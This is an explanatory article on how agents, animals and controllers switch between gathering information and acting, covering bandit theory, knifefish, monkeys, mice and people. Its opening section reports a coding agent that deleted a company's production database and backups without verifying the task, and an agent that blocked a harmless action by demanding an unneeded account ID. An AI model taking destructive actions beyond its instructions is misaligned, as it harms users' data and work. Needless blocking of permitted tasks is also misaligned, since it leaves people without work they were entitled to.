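# Switching between exploring and exploiting in AI agents: when to gather information and when to act

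## What does it mean for an agent to switch between exploring and exploiting?

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Often it does not fully know its surroundings or what its user wants, so it must divide its effort between doing the task and finding out more. In *explore mode*, an agent chooses actions mainly to gain information. In *exploit mode*, it chooses actions mainly to achieve its task using what it already knows. *Mode switching* means alternating between the two in separate periods instead of blending them at every moment. Biologists study it in animals, engineers in control systems, and computer scientists in programs that learn from rewards. It is also relevant to software agents built on language models.

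A developer asks a coding agent, a program that writes and runs commands for them, to "clean up the old database". The server holds two databases that might fit the description, and "clean up" could mean delete, archive or remove duplicate rows. The agent can immediately delete the database that more likely fits. It can first run read-only commands to list the databases, check when each last received new data, and see whether a backup exists. Or it can ask the developer. Each read-only command or question is a *probe*, a single action that gathers information.

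Agents in real use sometimes delete data before checking whether they should. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that misinterpreted a routine task at a car-rental software company and deleted the company's production database and backups, causing a 30-hour outage. When the founder asked the agent why it had done this, its reply, reprinted by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, included the words "I guessed instead of verifying". A language model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, though this one fits the outcome.

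Other agents have made mistakes similar to the one in the company's case. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that the model was at least partly at fault in 168. The most common model failure was an action that did not match the user's intent, such as deleting files when the user had asked to archive them. The wording of instructions contributes to these mistakes. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, 31 of the altered instructions (35.6 per cent) belonged to a group with phrases like "clean up" or "only the final version", which agents carried out by deleting or overwriting originals. Agents can also check when they don't need to. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to hold back, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 blocked a harmless action by asking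 for a customer's account ID that the task did not require. A rule for checking first has to guard against both acting too soon and asking for unnecessary information.

### The basic terms

The *state* is everything about the agent's surroundings that affects what happens next, such as which database the live website uses or whether a backup exists. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has seen so far. The *reward* is a number that scores an action in a given state. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected sum of rewards.

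An agent rarely sees the state directly. It receives observations, which can be partial or noisy, and forms a *state estimate* from them. The fullest estimate gives a probability for every possible state, given all past observations and actions. Murphy calls this a belief state. The agent's uncertainty is how spread out those probabilities are. Suppose the coding agent assigns each of the two databases a 50 per cent probability of being the one the user means. The entropy of that estimate, a standard measure of spread, is 1 bit. If a query then shows that one database has received nothing for two years, and the probabilities move to 95 and 5 per cent, the entropy falls to about 0.29 bits.

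A *language-model agent* is an agent whose policy is a language model connected to tools. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines the set-up formally. The agent receives a goal *g* in ordinary language. At each step, the model reads the goal and the history *H* of observations and actions so far, then produces the next action. The reward at the end is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This set-up does not require the agent to estimate the state explicitly or to quantify its uncertainty. Murphy notes that an older kind of policy, which also compresses its history into a neural network's memory, typically does not plan to gather information because it has no explicit notion of uncertainty, although training across many related tasks can produce this behaviour. The coding agent is in a similar position, since it may well look before it deletes something, but no explicit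 estimate of uncertainty requires it to.

The simplest mathematical setting for exploring and exploiting is the *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and can learn about an option only by trying it. The name comes from slot machines, and the options are called "arms". The agent's knowledge changes over time, but the state of its environment doesn't. *Regret* is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. If two website layouts earn an average of 5 and 4 cents a visit, each visit to the worse layout adds one cent of regret.

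### Three ways to arrange exploring in time

One way to switch is to do all the exploring first. The coding agent spends its first ten commands reading, perhaps asks one question, then chooses a database and deletes until it has finished. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) gives the standard commercial example. A company shows two versions of its website to equal numbers of visitors for a while, then keeps the version that did better for the rest of the month. The length of the test may be fixed in advance or depend on the results, but the choice is final once the test ends. This is a weakness because the chosen version may do badly later, when the company is no longer comparing it with the other.

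Ye and colleagues propose a looser form for language-model agents, which they call Explore-then-Act. The agent first spends a fixed number of steps in the environment without a task, then writes a summary of what it found. It receives the goal only after that, with the summary in its prompt. The model keeps reading its own history as it works, so it can still react to surprises, but it has no more steps reserved for exploring.

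A second arrangement mixes a little exploring into every step. Under the textbook rule, ε-greedy, the agent takes the action that currently looks best with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. With ε at 0.1 and two possible actions, the agent picks the better-looking one 95 per cent of the time, no matter how much better it looks. This rule is unsafe for the database, because a random command might drop a table. A milder method adds a bonus to each action's score for what the agent will learn from it. The coding agent might delete tables one at a time, least important first, and check whether anything breaks, so that each deletion both advances the task and provides information.

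The third arrangement is repeated switching. The coding agent reads for a while, begins to delete, and finds a table that received new data three minutes ago, which casts doubt on its estimate that nobody uses the database. It stops deleting, lists the open connections, asks the user about that table, and resumes when it has the answer. The recent write is a *trigger*, a signal that starts or ends a period of exploring.

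*Learning actionable information landscapes for multimodal active sensing in hawkmoths* (Sharafeldin, Sponberg and colleagues, 2026) turns such a trigger into an exact rule. A simulated moth searches a flower for the small opening that leads to the nectar. At every step, a perception model computes the entropy of its estimate of the flower, and the controller smooths this entropy over time so that one odd reading has little effect. The controller explores until the smoothed entropy falls below one threshold, then exploits until the entropy rises above a second, higher threshold. The gap between the thresholds keeps the controller from switching rapidly back and forth when the entropy hovers near a single value.

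The same study compares all three arrangements and a controller that never explores on purpose. One version switches once at a preset step, one uses ε-greedy, one adds an information bonus to the task reward throughout, and one switches repeatedly by threshold. Repeated switching learned fastest and reached the highest average success in three of the four training conditions. In the fourth, a flat flower with no pattern, it finished about level with the information bonus. The researchers set the thresholds by hand, so the result shows how well repeated switching can work with good thresholds, but gives less evidence about how easy those thresholds are to find.

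The ways of arranging exploration and exploitation overlap. For two-armed bandits, the single-phase strategy explores once and then commits to one arm. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) runs that cycle a second time, which lowers its regret over a long run to the best that any strategy can achieve.

### Three activities that share a name

Much confusion in this subject comes from the word "exploring", which different fields apply to different jobs.

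For an electric fish keeping its place inside a moving shelter, exploring means working out where it is. *Active Sensing Subserves Task-Level Control* (Lamperski, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes the fish as alternating between fast movements that improve its sensing and slow ones that hold its position. In the paper's simulation, the controller has a model of how the body responds to a push of the fin, but it doesn't have the body's current position. Disturbances from the water keep changing that position, so uncertainty grows again and the exploring never ends. The paper distinguishes this from the older usage in foraging research, where an animal exploits by staying at a food source and explores by leaving to find another. An animal that is exploiting a meal in the foraging sense may also switch between exploring and exploiting movements to handle the prey.

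In reinforcement learning, exploring usually means learning which actions lead to rewards. The agent starts without knowing how the environment responds or where the rewards are, and finds out over many attempts. *When Should Agents Explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2021) compares this exploration to a person learning to ride a bicycle while otherwise eating, sleeping and working as usual.

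Language-model agents have a third task, which is to learn about a particular environment or user before acting. For example, training gives a model a great deal of general knowledge about databases, but not about the specific server it is working on. Ye and colleagues use the term *premature exploitation* for when an agent acts on assumptions from its training before it has learned enough about its current situation.

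A theorem about one of these jobs can fail, or even reverse, for another. Garivier and colleagues prove that exploring once and then committing increases regret in a two-armed bandit with normally distributed rewards. When the agent does not know the gap Δ between the two averages, the best strategy of this kind has regret that grows like 4 log *T*/Δ over *T* steps, twice the 2 log *T*/Δ achieved by a strategy free to mix exploring and exploiting throughout. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) derives the same limits for committing strategies by a newer method. It also points out that the exploring phase must be defined as following a sampling pattern fixed beforehand. Otherwise, a mixing strategy that never commits would count as "exploring" to the end, and the definition would no longer imply any extra regret.

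It would be easy to conclude that a coding agent should not do its looking up front. But regret in this theorem counts every visitor who sees the worse website during the test. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, study the case where the test itself costs no reward and only the final choice matters. They contrast two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the test subjects are the patients, and every wrong treatment does harm. A cosmetics company tests its creams first and sells one afterwards, so a bad cream in the test hardly matters. For the cosmetics case they measure *simple regret*, the shortfall of the option finally recommended. Their main theorem, for three or more arms with yes-or-no rewards, says that the better a strategy's guarantee on regret during the test, the worse the best guarantee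 it can offer on the final recommendation. A strategy that keeps regret low tries the poor-looking arms only rarely, and so now and then it goes on misjudging a good one. Sampling every arm equally makes simple regret shrink exponentially with the number of tests, whereas the usual low-regret strategies manage at best a polynomial rate. (With few tests the low-regret strategies can still come out ahead.)

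Exploring with read-only queries is like a cosmetics trial. The queries take some time but delete nothing, so the agent should be judged by whether it finally deletes the right thing. An agent that deletes tables one by one to see what breaks is closer to a medical trial, where the tests themselves can do harm, so the warning against a single exploring phase applies more strongly.

It also matters whether the agent can try again. Pîslar and colleagues trained agents on Atari video games for two billion frames and scored each agent with a separate process that always took the action that looked best. A disastrous exploratory move could spoil a training game but not the reported score, and another game followed. The coding agent, by contrast, has one server and one attempt. The fish's controller must be ready to explore indefinitely because the position it deals with drifts, whereas a database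 that nobody else touches will stay as the agent found it. Some studies fit more than one category. The simulated moth explores to locate one flower's opening, a problem like the fish's, but the study compares controllers by how quickly they learn over many flowers.

### How much, how and when

Pîslar and colleagues also separate three questions about exploring. *How much* is the share of an agent's steps that are exploratory. *How* is the way it chooses exploratory actions, which could be at random, towards whatever is new, or towards whatever would reduce uncertainty most. *When* is how those steps are spread over time. An agent that explores for 20 of its 100 steps can use the same method in one block at the start, on every fifth step, or in four bursts of five after something unexpected. In their Atari experiments, the amount of exploration alone did not predict how well an agent did,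 which is good reason to treat timing as a separate question.

Kim, Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *An Autonomous Non-monolithic Agent with Multi-mode Exploration based on Options Framework*, observe that most research on exploration in reinforcement learning has dealt with how to explore. When to switch has had less attention, and *Learning When to Switch* (2025) still calls it an open challenge. The paper gives the example of an agent that stops exploring a maze after seeing 40 per cent of it, which is too late in a simple maze and too early in a complicated one.

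Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the question of when to explore has been neglected because many exploration methods come from bandit problems, where it does not arise. As stated, this is too strong, because the result of Garivier and colleagues is about timing in a bandit. In a bandit with fixed rewards, no outside event makes one moment better for exploring than another, but exploring can taper off as the agent's knowledge grows. Lamperski and colleagues note that once rewards can change, good strategies watch for rising uncertainty and start exploring again.

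An agent that moves through different situations can explore for a single step, a stretch within one attempt, a whole attempt, or all of training. Exploration schedules, which set how much an agent explores at each stage of learning, determine part of this timing in advance. Switching also requires a trigger. Pîslar and colleagues call a trigger *blind* if it ignores the agent's situation, like a counter that starts a period of exploring after every 100 steps, and *informed* if it depends on something the agent has computed, usually a stand-in for uncertainty. The signal that ends a period can differ from the one that starts it. If both worked the same way, the agent would spend about half its time exploring, whatever the task.

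The last part is which mode the agent starts in. Starting in explore mode helped in some of the Atari games and hurt in others. An agent that has seen the opening of a game thousands of times gains little by exploring it again. Pîslar and colleagues point out that in other tasks, early actions can determine which options remain later. A command that deletes a database is one example.

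## Do animals explore and exploit in separate periods?

Many animals gather information in bursts of movement and carry on with their task in the quieter stretches between. The best-studied case is a small electric fish, but recordings of people, insects and even amoebae show a similar pattern. Monkeys, mice and people who choose repeatedly among uncertain rewards also alternate between trying their options and settling on one. It is harder to show that the bursts belong to a separate explore mode, because an animal that continuously varies how much it explores might leave much the same record.

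### Electric fish in a tube

The glass knifefish, *Eigenmannia virescens*, surrounds itself with a weak electric field and detects nearby objects by how they change it. It spends the day inside cover such as vegetation or root masses, and moves with the cover when it sways in the current. It does the same in a plastic tube in the laboratory. A long ribbon fin lets it swim backwards almost as well as forwards, so nearly all of this behaviour takes place along a single line and is easy to measure. The fish uses the same fin, and the same back-and-forth movement, to hold its position and to sense the tube, so the two purposes conflict.

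Biswas, Lamperski and colleagues (2023), in *Mode switching in organisms for solving explore-vs-exploit problems*, filmed five of these knifefish inside a tube. In each trial, the tube moved back and forth for ten seconds and then stopped, and the researchers analysed the next 40 seconds, filmed at 100 frames a second. Holding position in a still tube takes only small corrections, so they attributed any large movement to active sensing, in which an animal uses energy to change what its senses receive. Each fish completed 7 to 10 trials in near darkness (about 0.3 lux) and 7 to 10 in bright light (about 80 lux). Knifefish hold their position by sight as well as by their electric sense, so they have poorer information in the dark.

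The fish's recorded velocities had a sharp peak near zero and broad "shoulders" on either side, which means that the fish was nearly still for much of the time but also made many fast movements in both directions. If it had explored all the time by adding a little random motion to its corrections, its velocities would have roughly followed a normal distribution, or bell curve. A Gaussian mixture, which adds several bell curves together, fit the data better than a single curve on all three measures used. The mixture needed three curves: a narrow one in the centre for slow movements, and a wider one on each side for fast movements forwards and backwards. Adding more curves improved the fit only modestly.

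The researchers then sorted every moment of each trial into a slow mode, which they interpret as exploiting, and a fast mode, which they interpret as exploring. All five fish spent over 1.7 times as much time in the slow mode with the lights on as in the dark. They also switched between modes more often in the dark. The researchers recorded 48 fast movements by one representative fish with the lights off and 13 with them on.

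This sorting needs a boundary between slow and fast, and the main method places it where the fitted curve bends from the peak into the shoulders. The researchers used one setting of that method throughout, except for the first fish in the dark, where they chose a different value so that the central peak would hold less than 60 per cent of the area, as it did for the other fish. This adjustment pushes the first fish's result towards the expected one. However, the other four fish gave that result without any adjustment, and a second method, which uses the order of positions in time, found three similar groups of movements.

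The researchers measured how far the fish's velocities were from a normal distribution using *kurtosis*, which describes how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Kurtosis was higher in the light and fell towards 3 in the dark. This surprised the researchers, who had expected poor sensing to make the fish explore more and so push the velocities further from a normal distribution.

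A calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose that slow velocities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per second, and fast ones a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. If a fish is in its fast mode 10 per cent of the time, the kurtosis of its velocities is about 12.7, because its few bursts are extreme compared with everything else it does. At 50 per cent the kurtosis is about 5.3. At 100 per cent it is 3, the value for a single bell curve. A fish that never left its slow mode would also have a kurtosis of 3, so kurtosis alone is not enough to tell how much a fish explores.

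Darkness might also affect a knifefish for reasons unrelated to poor sensing, since the species rests by day and is active at night. In *Tuning movement for sensing in an uncertain world*, Chen, Murphey and MacIver (2020) kept knifefish in the dark throughout. They played an electrical jamming signal of varying intensity into the water while the fish followed a moving tube. The fish moved more when the jamming weakened their electric sense. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed these recordings and found the same peak and shoulders, with lower kurtosis under jamming. Since the lighting did not change, the extra movement seems to follow from poor sensing.

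The movement could still be restlessness, since a fish that has lost track of its shelter might just fidget. Biswas, Arend and colleagues had already tested this in *Closed-Loop Control of Active Sensing Movements Regulates Sensory Slip* (2018) by changing how much feedback a fish got from its own movements. A computer tracked the fish and, when the fish was at *x*, moved the tube to *gx*, where the experimenters chose *g*. The fish feels the tube shift by (*g* − 1)*x* relative to its body, which the researchers call sensory slip. With *g* at 0, the tube stays still and a swim of one centimetre produces one centimetre of slip. With *g* at −1, the tube moves the opposite way and the slip doubles. With *g* at 0.5, the tube follows the fish halfway and the slip is half a centimetre.

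Over this fourfold range, six fish changed how much they swam to keep the slip nearly constant. When a setting demanded more swimming, they swam farther, but their typical speed hardly changed. A model in which slip stays exactly constant explained 88 per cent of the variation in movement in the light and 65 per cent in the dark, where slip fell somewhat at the settings that demanded the most swimming. In a further test, the researchers replayed recordings of the tube's movements from trials with *g* at −1, so the tube moved exactly as before but no longer responded to the fish. The fish then swam about twice as much.

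This is good evidence that knifefish control these movements according to what they feel and are not just fidgeting. It also fits what engineers know about sensors that respond only to change, since a fish that kept perfectly still would soon lose its sense of where the tube was. But the 2018 experiment does not show that the fish has two modes, because a fish could hold its slip at a target level by adjusting its movement continuously.

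### Ten more species

Biswas and colleagues also reanalysed published recordings of ten other species. In every species, the distribution of velocities had a sharp peak at slow movements and broad shoulders, and a three-part mixture again described it better than a single bell curve.

| Animal | Movement | Setting | Does the main text compare better and poorer sensing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Body sway | Standing still | Yes |
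| Human | Tiny eye movements (microsaccades) | Holding the gaze on one point | No |
| House mouse | Movements of both eyes | Catching crickets | No |
| Big brown bat | Ear movements | Locating a mealworm by echo | No |
| Eastern mole | Head movements | Finding earthworms by smell | No |
| American cockroach | Movement while tracking an odour plume | Following a sex pheromone | No |
| Carolina sphinx hawkmoth | Sweeps of the proboscis | Feeling for a flower's nectary | Yes |
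| Three hawkmoth species, including the Carolina sphinx | Sideways flight | Following a swaying flower by sight | No |
| Two species of amoeba | Sideways probing by pseudopods | Responding to an electric field | No |

The comparisons between better and poorer sensing matter most, because they test a prediction instead of just matching the shape of a velocity distribution. When people standing still had less sensory information, the distribution of their sway velocities moved closer to a bell curve and they switched more often between slow and fast sway, as the fish did in the dark. The hawkmoth uses touch to follow a flower's curved surface to the nectar, and the kurtosis of its proboscis movements fell on artificial flowers whose shape gave weaker cues. The paper's abstract reports this dependence on sensory quality for all ten species, which is more than the comparisons in its main text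 show.

The researchers conclude that mode switching evolved separately in many lineages as a solution to the same problem. The recordings are varied, but they all come from behaviours in which movement plausibly helps an animal to sense something, and the paper does not compare them with movements that have little to do with sensing. Animals may also move in bursts because of how their muscles work or because it saves energy. If walking to a familiar nest gave the same peak and shoulders, the shape would be much weaker evidence of exploring.

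Fast movement also does not mean exploring in every species. Lamperski and colleagues, who include most of the fish researchers, point out that people see an object in detail during the pauses between large eye movements, when its image falls on the most sensitive part of the retina. The rapid movement determines what a person looks at, but much of the information arrives while the eye is nearly still. The fish researchers' model relies on inertia, which hardly matters to a single-celled amoeba in water, and they describe the amoeba results only as consistent with mode switching.

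### Reading the mode from a series of choices

More evidence comes from bandit problems, in which an animal explores to find out which option gives rewards. Researchers often use a "restless" bandit, in which each option's chance of reward drifts over time. The animal has to retry options that used to be poor, because one of them may have become the best.

Shourkeshti, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Pupil size predicts exploration through critical slowing in prefrontal dynamics*, studied two macaques that chose among three targets by looking at one of them. The monkeys completed 21,793 trials over 28 sessions. Each target had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of giving a reward, and on any trial there was a 10 per cent chance that this figure would rise or fall by ten percentage points. Nothing on the screen indicated the current chances.

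A single choice does not show whether a monkey is exploring, since it may try the best target just to learn about it. The researchers therefore used a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that each choice depends on an unseen state and infers the states from the order of the choices. The model has one explore state, in which the monkey is equally likely to pick any of the three targets, and three exploit states, one for each target, in which the monkey always picks that target. Only two numbers are fitted to the data, the chance that an exploring monkey will still be exploring on the next trial and the chance that an exploiting monkey will still be exploiting. An algorithm then finds the most probable sequence of states.

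Suppose a monkey picks target A eight times, then B, C and A, and then C eight times. A monkey choosing at random among three targets would pick the same one eight times in a row only about once in 2,200 attempts, so the model labels the long runs as exploiting and the choices between them as exploring, without using the rewards.

An older method does use the rewards. It fits a reinforcement-learning model to estimate each option's value, and counts any choice of a lower-valued option as exploring. It therefore treats every mistake as exploration and misses exploratory choices that happen to land on the best option. In the macaques, the hidden Markov labels accounted for more of the variation in response times and brain activity than the older labels did. Chen, Knep and colleagues compared the two sets of labels in mice in *Sex differences in learning from exploration* (2021) and found a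 correlation of only 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The hidden Markov model labelled about 15 per cent of the macaques' choices as exploring. Shourkeshti and colleagues then looked at the monkeys' pupils, whose size under constant light is a rough guide to arousal. The pupils grew over the trials before a period of exploring, were largest around its start, and began to shrink while the monkey was still exploring. A run of missed rewards could explain this, since it makes both exploring and wide pupils more likely. The researchers therefore compared stretches of six or more exploit trials that led to exploring with stretches that had the same rewards but didn't lead to exploring. The pupils were still larger in the stretches that led to exploring.

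Neural activity in the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps direct gaze, also differed between periods labeled as exploring and exploiting. The activity of groups of neurons predicted which target a monkey would choose much better during exploiting than during exploring. During exploring, the activity also varied more between trials on which the monkey made the same choice. This disorder tended to be greater when the monkey's pupils were wider. The monkeys also took longer to respond as a period of exploring approached, which the researchers compare to the way some physical systems slow down before a sudden change of state.

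The labelling used no pupil or neural data, so the labels must reflect something real about the monkeys. It is less clear whether they mark two separate states, because the link between wide pupils and disordered neural activity also held within exploit trials alone. Arousal seems to vary continuously across both kinds of period and to make a switch more likely as it rises, particularly after missed rewards. This would fit a trigger with a threshold. However, the evidence comes from two animals, and the study did not change arousal to see whether exploring followed.

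Chen and colleagues gave a similar task with two options to 32 mice, half of them male and half female. About 80 per cent of the runs in which a mouse kept choosing the same option were short, averaging 1.7 trials, compared with the two trials expected from random choice. The rest averaged 6.8 trials. Males and females earned similar rewards, but the model labelled 73 per cent of the males' choices as exploring and 55 per cent of the females', mainly because males kept exploring for longer once they had started. A male that was exploring had a 92 per cent chance of continuing on the next trial, against 83 per cent for a female, which implies bouts of roughly 13 and 6 trials. Females learned more from each reward while they explored.

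The mouse researchers also tried more complicated hidden Markov models, including one in which a reward could affect the chance of switching. The simplest version did best on a standard score that penalises extra parameters. This helps in choosing among hidden Markov models, but because they all contain explore and exploit states, the comparison could not show that mice have such states.

### A switch in single brain cells

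Achterberg, Kadohisa and colleagues (2022), in *A One-Shot Shift from Explore to Exploit in Monkey Prefrontal Cortex*, tried more directly to rule out a gradual change. The task fixed when the monkeys explored and when they exploited, so the researchers did not have to infer the mode from behaviour. Two monkeys saw four familiar objects on a screen, one or two of which were targets that brought food when touched. In the first cycle of a problem, a monkey tried objects until it had found the targets. In the next three cycles, it could pick the same targets again. When there was only one target, the monkeys usually learned it from a single success.

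The researchers recorded 254 cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex. When the objects appeared, 44 cells fired at different rates in the first and last cycles, some more strongly during exploring and others during exploiting. When the monkey learned whether its choice was right, 52 cells differed in this way. The researchers picked out these cells using one part of the data and checked them on the rest, which guards against selecting cells that differed by chance. In problems with one target, the cells' activity changed between the first and second cycles, then stayed about the same. If a monkey made a mistake in the second cycle, which suggested that it had not yet learned the target, the activity of the cells that preferred exploring stayed closer to its earlier pattern.

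The data did not support two gradual explanations for this apparent jump. The first is that the cells followed the monkey's expectation of a reward. As the monkey eliminates objects in the first cycle, the chance that the next new one is the target rises from a quarter to a third, then a half, and finally to certainty. The cells' activity should then have changed step by step during that cycle, but the researchers found no significant trend of that kind. The second is that the cells signalled prediction error, the difference between the reward a monkey expects and the one it gets. They should then have responded differently to hits and misses, but on average the explore and exploit cells did not.

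These are better tests than the fit of a mixture because they compare the two-state account with specific continuous ones. But the groups contained between 15 and 37 cells, so the tests could have missed a weak trend. More importantly, the task had two parts, and a change in the display marked the end of each cycle. The monkeys had an outside signal that the time for searching was over. The experiment shows that the prefrontal cortex can change its activity abruptly when a task requires it, but an animal that has to decide for itself when to stop exploring may do so less abruptly.

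The cells that distinguished exploring from exploiting when the objects appeared were also unrelated to the cells that did so at feedback. An exploring monkey has to pick something new when the objects appear and learn from the result at feedback, so it makes sense that different cells take part. But this means the researchers did not find a single "explore" signal that stays on for as long as the monkey explores.

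### Two patterns without two modes

*Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* (Zid, Laurie and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for a switching rule in people, but also raises a serious problem for the usual way of detecting one. In the first experiment, 258 people chose 300 times between two decks of cards whose share of winning aces drifted over time.

Most psychological models of this task assume that people estimate the value of every option and compare them, with some randomness. In these models, people switch between decks by chance when two seem about equally good, but they never decide to explore. In foraging models, by contrast, an animal tracks how good its current patch is and leaves when the value falls below a threshold. Zid and colleagues built a version of this for the card game. Their model learns the value of staying with the current deck and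 explores when that value drops too low.

People behaved more like foragers. The value of the unchosen deck had almost no influence on them, and only three participants showed the pattern that comparing both decks would produce. People switched more when both decks were poor, as a threshold predicts. The foraging model described their choices better than the standard comparison model and all but one of its extended versions that were tested. With that version's extension added, the foraging model again did better. Four more experiments gave the same result for groups as a whole, with up to four options, faster-changing rewards and people tested in person. In simulations, agents that compared the options earned more than agents that foraged.

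The threshold works as a trigger, and it seems to be fairly stable in each person. When 29 people played once on a touchscreen and once by moving their eyes, their fitted thresholds in the two games correlated at 0.79. But the threshold is on how good the current option is, so a person following the foraging rule would stay with a good deck however little they knew about the other one. The proposed trigger for the fish is uncertainty about its position, and for the macaques arousal seems to play a part. The evidence for switching in these cases therefore doesn't show that they share one mechanism.

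Simulations by Zid and colleagues show why a separate explore mode is hard to detect. They had both models play the game, and the runs of choices from both fell into two patterns, one of fast switching and one of slow. The standard model has no explore mode, yet when the researchers fitted a hidden Markov model to its choices, they found an explore state that took up about 42 per cent of the time in the long run, close to the 39 per cent they found for people. So an agent that does the same calculation on every trial can produce a mixture of short and long runs, like the one in the mice, as long as its two options are sometimes close in value and sometimes far apart.

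The details still favour the foraging model. People who were exploiting had a 93.9 per cent chance of continuing on the next trial, which implies periods of about 16 trials. The chance was 90.9 per cent in the standard model, or about 11 trials, and 93.7 per cent in the foraging model. Four people chose the same deck all 300 times, which happens occasionally in the foraging model and almost never in the standard model. Researchers should therefore do more than find an explore state in people's data. They should also fit the hidden Markov model to simulated agents of both kinds and check which agents resemble the people.

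Exploring was also less simple than in the foraging model and the hidden Markov model, which both treat it as a random pick. When people had three options, about 16 per cent favoured one alternative over the other while exploring, and these people were about as likely to favour the worse one as the better one. Many returned to an option they had recently left. Zid and colleagues suggest that a better model would keep track of the last option a person exploited and the one they know least about.

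### Are the fish's modes really discrete?

Velocities raise the same difficulty as choices. The peak and shoulders rule out a single bell curve of fixed width, but a fish can depart from that curve without having two modes. If a fish's activity rises and falls smoothly, its velocities at any moment could follow a bell curve that is narrow when the fish is calm and wide when it is active. The velocities pooled over time would then have a sharp peak and heavy tails. One distribution with this shape is Student's *t*, which arises when the variance of a bell curve itself varies in a particular smooth way. With six degrees of freedom, its kurtosis is 6.

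Biswas and colleagues compared their three-part mixture only with a single bell curve and with larger mixtures, so this alternative remains open. They call the broad shoulders "a signature (if not definitive proof)" of mode switching. Their simulations add some support. A controller that started and stopped exploring at two thresholds of uncertainty reproduced the shape, while one that explored at constant strength did not. But constant exploring is the easiest continuous alternative to rule out. A controller that explored more strongly as its uncertainty rose and less as it fell, without any threshold, would be harder to rule out.

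The most developed continuous alternative to separate modes is *ergodic information harvesting*. Chen, Murphey and MacIver took this method from an earlier paper and used it in the study with the jamming experiment. It keeps a running estimate of where an object is and calculates how much a sensor could learn at each place. It then plans a path that spends more time where there is more to learn, while limiting the energy used, and revises the plan after new measurements. The same calculation produces every movement, so the method has no separate explore and exploit modes, but it still produces wiggles and occasional large detours like those of real animals. Poorer sensing also leads to larger movements in this method, so the extra movement of a fish in the dark or with its sensing jammed is not by itself evidence for separate modes.

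Biswas and colleagues argue that the velocities distinguish the two accounts. They write that ergodic information harvesting produces "the opposite trend in kurtosis" from the one they saw in animals. In animals, kurtosis falls as sensing gets worse, so for this method it should rise. But the next sentence of the accepted manuscript explains why the method "leads to decrease in kurtosis", which would be the same trend as in the animals. One of the two statements must be wrong, and until someone checks them against the paper's extended data tables, this argument should carry little weight. Even if the trends do differ, that would be evidence against only one continuous method. The researchers also suggest adding separate periods of sensing to ergodic information harvesting, so they do not regard its way of planning movements as incompatible with modes.

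There may also be more than two modes. *Sensory Cues Modulate Smooth Pursuit and Active Sensing Movements* (Uyanik, Stamper and colleagues, 2019), which shares some authors with the later fish study, describes knifefish in a moving tube. Besides smoothly following the tube, the fish made four other kinds of movement, which the paper calls wiggles, scanning, drift and reset. Dividing these into fast and slow would group very different movements together. A real switch also need not be between exploring and exploiting. *Attentional switching in larval zebrafish* (2025) describes young fish that hold their position in a moving stream and sometimes enter an "inattentive" state. It suggests that the fish are then attending to another problem, such as a predator, a neighbour or food. A knifefish could likewise make a burst of fast movement because it has temporarily stopped caring about its position.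 The 2018 experiment makes this less likely as a general explanation, since those fish adjusted their swimming to keep the slip constant.

A better test of whether the two modes are discrete would examine how the fish uses feedback. Lamperski and colleagues argue that the fish moves to reduce slip in exploit mode and to create it in explore mode, so a burst involves a change of policy as well as more movement. An experimenter could shift the tube slightly during slow and fast periods and compare the responses. If the fish corrected for the shift in the same way in both, the fast periods would look like ordinary position-keeping with extra movement added. The simulated controller works this way, since it keeps correcting its position while it explores.

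The lengths of the periods could also help show what makes the fish switch. Lamperski and colleagues still treat as an open question whether it switches at regular intervals, at random, or in response to some internal state such as uncertainty. To calculate how often the fish switched, the 2023 study used a model in which the chance of switching at any moment does not depend on how long the current period has lasted. That would produce many very short quiet periods and a few long ones. If the fish instead switches when its uncertainty crosses a threshold, very short quiet periods should be rare, because uncertainty takes time to build up again after a burst.

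## Why does a controller with only a task goal need to gather information?

Many engineered controllers never explore. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with its target, and its reading is equally good whether the heating is on or off. Lamperski and colleagues note that most controllers for electric motors also work directly from the difference between a measured value and its target. For a large class of problems, engineers have proved that a controller loses nothing by never exploring. But the proof depends on how the sensors work and does not cover a knifefish, whose sensors respond mainly to change.

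### Estimating first and acting second

Under the *separation principle*, one part of a controller uses measurements to form a best estimate of the state, and another part takes the action that would be best if that estimate were exactly true. This rule for choosing actions is called *certainty equivalence*.

This is the best possible design for the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, where the state and the measurements respond in proportion to what drives them, the noise follows a bell curve, and the cost is the sum of squared errors and squared effort. The estimator is a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. Sontag, Biswas and Cowan (2022), in *An observability result related to active sensing*, point out that the filter does not depend on the costs and the control rule does not depend on the noise.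 An engineer can therefore design each one separately.

Exploring is useless here because every action gives the controller the same amount of information. Suppose a cart moves by *u* when its motor pushes by *u*. The controller knows *u*, so it adds *u* to its estimate of the cart's position too. *u* then cancels when we subtract the estimate from the true position, so the error is the same whatever the motor did. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the general version, in which no control input can alter how the uncertainty of the estimate changes over time. The controller can therefore choose actions for the task alone. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) extends the result from bell-curve noise to a much wider class of noise, using the average state given all the measurements in place of the Kalman estimate.

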